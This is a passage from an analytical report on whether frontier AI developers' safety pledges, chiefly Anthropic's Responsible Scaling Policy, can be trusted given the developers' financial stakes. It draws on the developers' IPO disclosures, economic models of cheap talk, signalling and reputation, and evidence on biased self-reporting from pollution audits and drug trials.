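# Can frontier AI developers' safety pledges be trusted when the developers profit from changing them?

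## What the pledges say, who can change them, and who profits

A safety pledge is an AI developer's public statement of what it will or won't do to limit serious harm from its models. This report covers pledges by frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models. A developer usually gathers its pledges in one document called a frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer writes the document, judges its own compliance, and can rewrite the text.

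Most of these pledges take an if-then form. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) explained that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should adopt stricter safeguards. Biological weapons are the usual example. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it could help someone with modest resources and training make a dangerous pathogen. The framework treats that level of ability as a capability threshold and pairs it with two safeguards. One is classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. The other is security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anthropic switched on safeguards of this sort in May 2025. If the classifiers still let too much through on the planned launch day, the developer delays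 the launch until they are fixed. If that takes six weeks, the developer launches six weeks late and keeps selling its older models in the meantime.

Developers differ in how firmly they promise that wait. A pause commitment is a pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. An escape clause lets a developer relax its pledge if competitors do not keep similar ones. For instance, it might say that the developer will hold a model back only as long as its closest rivals would do the same. Anthropic removed its pause commitment when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) noted in the policy's change log that it remains free to halt development whenever it thinks fit, but it is no longer obliged to do so when safeguards are not ready.

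Developers also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the tests often leave room for argument. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, and admitted that such judgements had become more subjective than it would like. A developer can therefore loosen a pledge in practice, without changing its text, by interpreting unclear results in its own favour. Anthropic says that in unclear cases it has done the opposite and added the safeguards as a precaution.

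Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023 and hoped that competitors would copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and about a dozen companies now have one. California, New York and the European Union have since taken up the idea and begun to require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but each developer still writes its own.

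### Who can change a pledge

By May 2026 the RSP had gone through eight versions in 32 months. Some revisions only tidied the wording, but others changed what counts as dangerous. Version 3.3, for example, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's change log gives the date and substance of each revision but not who approved it, so finding out who has the power to change the policy requires looking at who controls the company.

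The clearest account of who controls Anthropic is in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so the ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the terms to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

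Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and it approves the choice of reviewers, but neither power lets it veto the text of the RSP. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this legal form lets the board weigh harm to outsiders when it decides whether to deploy a model. This protects a board that wants to be strict but fears a shareholder lawsuit. It presumably gives just as much room to a board that sincerely concludes that a looser pledge serves humanity better.

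### The sums involved

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and amended it a week later. The amendment reported revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, up from $1.38 billion in the same months of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue was $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $4.59 billion for all of 2025 (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*). The 2026 figures are unaudited, but the full-year 2025 figure should be audited because US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, mostly from an accounting charge it took because debt that converts into shares had risen in value. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is a better guide to how the business is doing.

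Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. The company listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 a share. That price valued it at about $1.1 trillion based on existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares still owed to employees and others, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. These valuations are based on market prices and are not audited.

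OpenAI has disclosed much less about its finances. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and in late October Saini and Wang reported that it was expected to list by early 2027. A confidential filing keeps the accounts out of public view, so until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have no audited revenue figure to compare with Anthropic's and must rely on what the company announces or what insiders tell reporters.

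### How a looser pledge earns money

The most direct gain from a looser pledge is time, because the developer can avoid delaying a release. Customers tend to move to whichever developer has the best model, and the lead changes quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third, and thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said only a few months often separate the leading US developers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth (an invented figure, for illustration), delaying its release by six weeks would cost about $770 million in sales.

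Safeguards also cost money to build and run. Classifiers use computing power, which Anthropic has been buying in a hurry. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term ones. Safety work also takes staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and in November it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It called the cost of the safeguards it introduced in 2025 reasonable, but warned that a single company might be unable to implement those it had sketched for more dangerous models. If that is right, a developer saves more by loosening its pledge as its models become more dangerous.

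Strict rules also turn customers away. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen will probably block some vaccine researchers, who may take their business elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to nine months of revenue, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The usage policies cover far more than catastrophic risk, so only part of this money relates to the RSP. But the estimate shows how much income can depend on what a developer prohibits and how hard it looks for violations.

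Safety pledges may also affect how easily a developer can raise capital. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of the computing bills are due regardless of usage, and Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. To a lender, a firm promise to stop selling new models under certain conditions means that income could stall while the bills continue, so a developer without such a promise should find it somewhat easier to borrow.

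A stock-market listing puts a single price on all these expectations. At the offer valuation of $1.1 trillion, a one per cent change in Anthropic's value is worth $11 billion, many times the cost of the delay in the calculation above. People close to the decision would receive the gain. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, while the founders must wait for up to a year. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that investors in the offering were paying for a race towards AI that acts more on its own, and that Anthropic itself had conceded that safety might not keep up.

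All this shows that developers have an incentive to loosen their pledges, but not that any developer did so for the money. The timing of the listing is weak evidence of that motive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion three months after the company dropped its pause commitment, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was also about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier, and that growth alone could explain the valuation.

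### How a strict pledge earns money

Anthropic also has a financial reason to keep people's trust. It sells mainly to other businesses, and a business that builds Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into its own products has to answer for Claude's mistakes. Anthropic told investors that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. It also told them that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel the company was not living up to it. Anthropic has more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so it has good reason to worry about departures.

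The weakest part of this case, at least in the United States in 2026, is the idea that a careful reputation earns a company lenient treatment from regulators. Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on safety and regulation might bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude in certain offensive operations.

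Caution does not seem to deter investors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He evidently did not expect this to put off buyers. Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The shares were up 8% at $99 around the time of the news, according to Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. One day's rise is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay for safety must badly hurt a developer's share price.

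So profit can favor either stricter or weaker pledges, and a developer's gain from changing its pledge is, by itself, weak evidence of why it made the change. Strictness can be profitable because customers and recruits reward a developer they believe to be careful. But most of them cannot see inside the company, so until something goes wrong, they will reward a pledge the developer means to drop next year as much as one it means to keep.

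### Keeping a pledge and improving it

When a developer announces a revised pledge and says it lowers risk, outsiders need to know whether the developer will keep it and whether, if kept, it would be better for safety than the old one. People often treat these as a single question of "trust", but a developer could keep a new pledge that is worse for safety than the one it replaced.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for the company to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests only three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. The revised policy lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The new deadline is easier to meet, but meeting it would not show whether the change made anyone safer. That depends on whether more careful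 testing catches more danger than a model can develop, unexamined, in three additional months, which in turn depends on how fast the models are improving.

Conversely, a developer can improve a pledge and then break it. For example, it might replace a vague promise to "test thoroughly" with a promise to let outside experts examine every model before release, then skip the examination for one model because a competitor is about to launch.

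## What economic theory says about an interested party's word

When a developer announces that a revised pledge lowers risk, it often profits if outsiders believe the claim. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mostly among job applicants, advisers and sellers, and much of what they found also applies to AI developers. It helps to start with a rule for how far any piece of evidence should shift a belief.

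### How far a statement should move a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an observer gave a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds the observer should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

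Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a change to a pledge is beneficial. The developer would call the change beneficial 95% of the time if it was, and 90% of the time if it wasn't (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so the developer's claim that the change is beneficial raises the outsider's belief from 50% to about 51%.

Now suppose the developer does something that a sincere developer would do 40% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an outsider who was 50% confident that the developer is sincere should become 80% confident. This holds even though most sincere developers would not take the action, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio.

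The 80% is the probability that the developer is sincere, but a sincere developer can still be wrong about what makes people safer. If sincere developers' changes are beneficial 70% of the time and insincere developers' changes 40% of the time, the same action raises the chance of a beneficial change only from 55% to 64%.

Repeating a weak claim adds little evidence. An outsider can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Matching the one action above would take 26 independent announcements, each with a ratio of 1.06. A blog post, an interview and a policy document from the same company are not independent, because they come from the same people with the same interests.

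A missing claim can be more informative than a claim. In the first example, the developer fails to call the change beneficial 5% of the time if it is beneficial and 10% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is one half, so an outsider's belief that the change is beneficial falls from 50% to 33%. If a developer loosens a pledge and never says that the new version is safer, outsiders therefore have some reason to doubt that it is.

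### Why free statements carry little information

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simple example: if an employer asks applicants how good they are, all of them will say they are good. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) states that such statements can convey information only if speakers with different private information want the listener to do different things. Good and bad applicants both want the job, so the employer learns nothing by asking. Sobel lists claims about quality as another case that doesn't meet this condition.

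Developers may differ from job applicants. A developer that fears a catastrophe as well as wanting revenue would want outsiders to trust a dangerous policy less than a safe one, but to trust either one somewhat more than they should. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such a speaker.

Economists usually explain the model with the uniform-quadratic case. In it, t is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how much freedom outsiders would give the developer if they knew everything it knows. The developer knows t, while outsiders think every value equally likely. The developer sends a message, and outsiders then choose an amount of freedom, a. Outsiders' loss is the square of the gap between a and t. The developer's loss is the square of the gap between a and t + b, where b is its bias, the extra freedom it always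 wants. The message itself doesn't affect either loss, and both sides know b.

Exact, honest reporting cannot last here. If outsiders took every report at face value, a developer with t = 0.3 and b = 0.1 would report 0.4 and get what it wanted. Outsiders would expect this and stop believing the reports.

A vaguer message can still be credible. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case of b = 0.1, in which the developer reports only whether t is below or above 0.3. Outsiders who hear "below" choose the middle of that range, 0.15, and those who hear "above" choose 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. A developer at 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below". It would like to exaggerate a little, but reporting "above" would exaggerate too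 much. Even this crude message reduces outsiders' average loss to 0.031, compared with 0.083 if they heard nothing.

The same reasoning shows how many distinct messages can survive. At each boundary between two ranges, the developer must be indifferent between them, so the point it wants, b above the boundary, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. This works only if each range is 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, of which the first has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since L has to be more than zero, N messages are possible only if

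2N(N−1)b < 1

The developer can use two messages only if its bias, b, is below 1/4, and three only if b is below 1/12. With a bias of 0.01, it could use seven. Once b reaches 1/4, outsiders learn nothing from anything the developer says, even though the two sides still agree that safer policies deserve more freedom.

The exact limit applies only to this model. Blume and colleagues found that if some messages get garbled at random, a developer with a bias between 1/4 and 1/2 can still convey something, because outsiders react less strongly to each message. Nobody has measured the bias b for an AI developer either, so the more useful result is that a smaller bias allows more precise communication. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that in the quadratic case both sides prefer the more informative outcome, so a developer has its own reasons to want outsiders to see its bias shrink. But he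 also notes that there is always an outcome in which outsiders ignore everything the developer says. The developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully, so outsiders are right to ignore them.

Wolitzky also describes an exception for comparisons. A seller with two goods wants the customer to buy either one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the customer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A developer that says its safeguards against biological misuse are stronger than its safeguards against hacking may deserve more belief than one that says both are strong. Wolitzky cautions that this result may be fragile, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

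A profit motive makes an interested party's claim uninformative, not false, so outsiders should believe roughly what they believed before hearing it. With the 95% and 90% figures from earlier, someone who thought a change 70% likely to be beneficial should move to 71%, and someone who thought it 20% likely should move to 21%. It would be a mistake to disbelieve the claim because the developer profits from it, or to believe it because the developer sounds sincere.

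The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prior, which has to come from studying the change itself. A revision that removes a safeguard probably deserves a lower prior than one that adds a safeguard because of what the revision does, which anyone can check by reading the text. Outsiders can also check the reasons a developer gives. If it argues that a test fails to measure the biological danger it was meant to measure, biologists can examine the argument without trusting the company.

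### When an action says more than words

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that when an employer cannot see ability directly, a capable worker can demonstrate it through education, even if that education teaches nothing useful on the job. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains that this works only if more able workers can get a degree more easily. Otherwise less able workers would get one too, and employers would learn nothing from it.

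A costly signal is credible only if it costs more for a party with something to hide. Suppose being trusted is worth $1 billion to any developer, and letting independent experts read its internal safety files costs a developer with sound files $200 million in staff time. A developer whose files are full of ignored warnings expects the same inspection to cost $1.5 billion. Only the developer with sound files will open them, so outsiders can tell the two apart. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

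Now suppose a six-week delay costs any developer $770 million. Both would pay that to gain trust worth $1 billion, so outsiders learn nothing from the delay. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. If the delay cost $1.2 billion and both developers cared only about money, neither would delay.

A delay can still separate a sincere developer from an insincere one if the sincere developer cares about preventing harm. Suppose it values the harm prevented by the delay at $300 million. A delay that costs $1.2 billion then costs it a net $900 million, which is worth paying for $1 billion of trust. The insincere developer would bear the full $1.2 billion, so it refuses. In this example, the delay separates the two only if it costs between $1 billion and $1.3 billion. So to judge a real sacrifice, outsiders need to know what it cost, what the developer got in return, and whether a less careful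 developer would have made the same trade.

Signals of this sort also waste resources. In Sobel's standard model, every sender except the lowest type spends more on the signal than it would if everyone already knew the truth. A careful developer would therefore spend extra because careless ones exist, which gives it a reason to prefer less wasteful ways of proving its case, such as evidence that outsiders can check.

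### When silence is bad news

Two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, examined what happens when a seller can prove its claims. According to the later paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, both assume that people can withhold information but cannot lie.

Imagine five developers whose safeguards would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test that anyone could verify. Each knows its own score and chooses whether to publish it. If all stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The average of those still silent is now 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, and the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 is left, and outsiders can work out its score from its silence.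 Economists call this unravelling.

If the unravelling worked perfectly, nobody would need to force developers to publish anything. But it requires outsiders to know that the developer has the result, and a developer that says nothing about a test may never have run it. The developer must also be able to prove that its safeguards are at least as good as it claims. If it could prove only that they are no better than a certain level, the unravelling would not start, because no developer gains by proving that.

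Publishing can also do harm. Details of how a model failed a biological weapons test might help someone build such a weapon, and details of a security system might help a thief. Suppose a developer with bad results always stays silent, and one with good results stays silent 30% of the time to avoid such harms. Silence then lowers an outsider's belief in good results from 50% to 23%. If developers with good results stay silent 90% of the time, silence lowers it only to 47%. How much a redacted page should lower an outsider's belief therefore depends on how often a developer with good results would have redacted it. The risk of harm is a much weaker excuse for redaction if outside experts can read the page under a promise of secrecy.

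Listeners also have to notice when information is missing. A customer who has never heard of a particular test won't wonder why a developer doesn't mention it.

### Learning from rivals

A competitor might disclose bad news that a developer withholds. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, again assuming that the facts are verifiable. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker, who knows which facts matter and what each party wants, may not need competition, because they can treat a single party's silence with suspicion. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, though it helps them more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

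The interests of AI developers are only partly opposed. Each would gain customers if people doubted a rival's safeguards, so each has a reason to point out the rival's failures. But all of them could save money if the public accepted looser pledges across the industry. A competitor's silence about a loosened pledge is therefore weak evidence that the change is harmless. Critics who gain nothing from looser pledges are a better check, though they usually know less about what happens inside the company.

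Wolitzky describes a way to get the truth from two informed but biased advisers. The decision-maker asks each separately and, if their answers differ, does something both would hate. For instance, a regulator might halt two developers' releases whenever they gave conflicting accounts of a danger both had studied. Neither could gain by lying while the other told the truth. Wolitzky says the assumption behind this example is not necessarily realistic. The method also requires both developers to know the truth, which they rarely do about each other's unreleased models.

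Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looked for outcomes that still hold when advisers may observe the facts imperfectly. He found that full disclosure is then impossible, but that consulting advisers with small and opposite biases helps. To assess a revised pledge, one might therefore ask a researcher who leans slightly towards caution and another who leans slightly towards faster release, rather than two developers that would both save money from the revision.

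### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A promise can fail even when the person making it is honest and hiding nothing. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow when the time comes, a problem called time inconsistency. They were mainly concerned with economic policy, and the Nobel Prize (2004) background paper on their work gives tax rates and monetary policy as examples.

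Flood defences are a simpler example. A government may want to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for a dam there. If people build anyway, the government will want to protect them, and the dam becomes the better choice. People who foresee this will build despite the announcement. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this problem can arise without a greedy ruler or citizens with conflicting goals, even when all households have identical tastes.

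A pause commitment has the same structure. Much of its benefit can come early, when recruits join because of it, competitors copy it and lawmakers take note. The developer has to forgo sales later, when a model is ready to sell but its safeguards are not ready. By then it already has the recruits, so it may decide to drop the promise without having changed its values or lied to anyone. Outsiders who understand this should discount the promise from the day the developer makes it, even if they are sure it is sincere.

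Fixed promises can also make people less safe. This could happen if a developer is held to a threshold it wrote three years ago and has since learned that the threshold measures the wrong thing. One remedy is to write the exceptions in advance, in an escape clause that names the conditions for relaxing the pledge. Outsiders can then check whether those conditions have been met. If the developer finds its reasons only after the pledge has become burdensome, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether it has learned something or is only avoiding the burden.

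### When reputation is enough

The usual reply is that developers that break their word will lose the trust of customers and staff. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models how this risk can keep sellers honest. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) explains that, in this model, buyers pay more than a product costs to make, and sellers keep quality high to go on earning that margin.

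A simple formula shows when this works. Let G be the one-off gain from breaking a promise and V the extra profit that trust brings each year. Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that the developer might earn next year, allowing for the chance that it never gets the opportunity. If breaking the promise destroys trust for good, the developer loses V every year from next year on. Those losses are worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on today, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). The promise is therefore worth keeping if

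G ≤ δV/(1−δ)

Suppose a developer can avoid a six-week delay and earn an extra $770 million by breaking a promise, and that being trusted is worth $500 million a year to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trust is worth $4.5 billion, so the developer keeps its promise.

Suppose the developer is in a fast race and sees a one-in-three chance each year that someone will win the market so decisively that the developer's reputation no longer matters. Its discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which reduces the value of future trust to $750 million and makes breaking the promise profitable. The race may also raise G, since a developer that launches six weeks late might lose customers for much longer than six weeks. In this simple model, reputation would stop holding developers to their promises even sooner if everyone knew exactly when the race would end. Developers would have no reason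 to keep promises in the final year, so nobody would expect them to, and the reason to keep promises the year before would disappear as well.

An imminent share sale can have a similar effect. An owner who plans to sell everything in a year and counts only the profits until then would value trust at $450 million, less than the $770 million gain. But the buyers are paying for later profits, so they will pay less if they can see that the developer has broken its word and believe this will drive customers away. The seller then bears the long-run cost. A sale therefore weakens the condition mainly when buyers don't find out before they buy or don't expect customers to care.

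If buyers expect a looser pledge to raise profits, the sale gives the owners more reason to loosen it, because they can collect years of expected gains at once. In the example, a one per cent rise in Anthropic's value at its listing would have been worth $11 billion, more than twice the value of future trust. The founders have to wait before selling, which gives them some reason to care about what happens after the listing but does not make them long-term owners.

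The formula also assumes that customers will discover a broken promise. If the chance of that is only 10%, the expected loss falls from $4.5 billion to $450 million, and breaking the promise pays even without a race or a share sale. Someone who buys bad soap finds out within a week, but a business that uses an AI model may never learn whether the model's safeguards would stop a person trying to make a pathogen, because hardly any of the business's users will try.

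When a developer can rewrite its pledges, even customers who watch closely have to decide what counts as a broken promise. Punishing every revision discourages the developer from correcting its mistakes, but accepting every revision lets it remove a pledge just before it would have to act on it, without losing any trust. To punish only the harmful revisions, customers would have to know which ones are harmful, and the developer usually knows far more about that than they do.

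## Experiments and field studies on people who profit from what they report

Economic theory assumes that interested parties work out when a misleading report will benefit them, and that listeners work out how far to believe it. Real people may be more honest or easier to fool than the theory assumes. Researchers have studied both possibilities in settings where they could check reports against other evidence. One of the most thorough tests took place among factories in western India.

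### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the firm. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

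Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor had taken them. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

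The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but in the back-checks, 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

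The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all the pollutants that the researchers compared:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, central payment, back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Auditors' "within the limit" readings that were true | 66% | 92% |

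The last row assumes that auditors passed every clean reading. If so, they also passed about 65% of the dirty readings under the old system and about 14% under the new one. An auditor's report that a reading was within the limit therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one. Someone who began with a 50% belief that a reading was clean should have moved to 61% after an auditor passed it under the old system, and to 88% under the new one.

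The new system changed how the same auditors reported, and did not simply attract more honest ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was not paying it. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the back-checks, they found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. An AI developer that picks and pays its own evaluator is in the position of a plant under the old system, so the evaluator's good reputation is only limited reassurance.

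Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The clearest fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The estimate is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings, though they had reason to think those readings were real.

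The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants reacted most. It used its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly against plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its water or power at least once. Accurate reports changed what plants did because the regulator was likely to act on them. An equally accurate report on an AI developer might change little if no regulator or customer would respond to a bad result.

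Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee without doing a better job. Even with back-checks, an auditor chosen by the plant has a reason to please a client that may hire it again. A developer that pays its evaluators a flat fee but keeps the right to choose them therefore can't cite the Gujarat result as support for that arrangement.

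The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against benefits that the researchers tentatively put at $7,300. But the experiment covered one state, Gujarat, for two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had gone on longer. In a companion paper, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under the old system, though this evidently wasn't enough to keep most auditors honest.

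### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false readings. In medical research, a sponsor may be able to get a favourable report without anyone falsifying a number, for example by testing its drug against a competitor's drug given at too low a dose.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined how often sponsored research favours the sponsor in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review draws on 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for a product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), according to posts collected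 by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research. At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

This comparison doesn't prove that sponsorship caused the difference. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, and honest trials of those products would come out well more often. Nineteen of the papers looked at the size of the effect, but Lundh and colleagues could not combine them because they reported data differently and their results varied. In the University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, nevertheless called it "definitive evidence" of bias, which seems too strong for the results alone.

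Lundh and colleagues found, across six papers, that a study's conclusions agreed with its own results less often when industry had paid for it (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. A company's skill at picking good drugs would not obviously produce that gap. But six papers are not many, and the interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference.

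Lundh and colleagues also concluded that the standard checks for bias, such as whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, could not explain the industry effect. Bero wants reviewers to count the source of funding as a possible bias in its own right. Similarly, an outsider could confirm that an AI developer ran a test correctly and still miss the bias, because the developer also chose which test to run and how hard to push the model. This research also suggests reading a developer's test results before its summary of them, and checking whether the results support the summary.

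### A pledge without penalties

The closest parallel to a voluntary safety pledge comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme with ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

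Under the programme, each company set its own targets and, once a year, assessed its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but by the end of the 1990s it had never expelled one for this.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996 to test whether members had become cleaner. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect if membership offered some protection from criticism and was easy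 to obtain.

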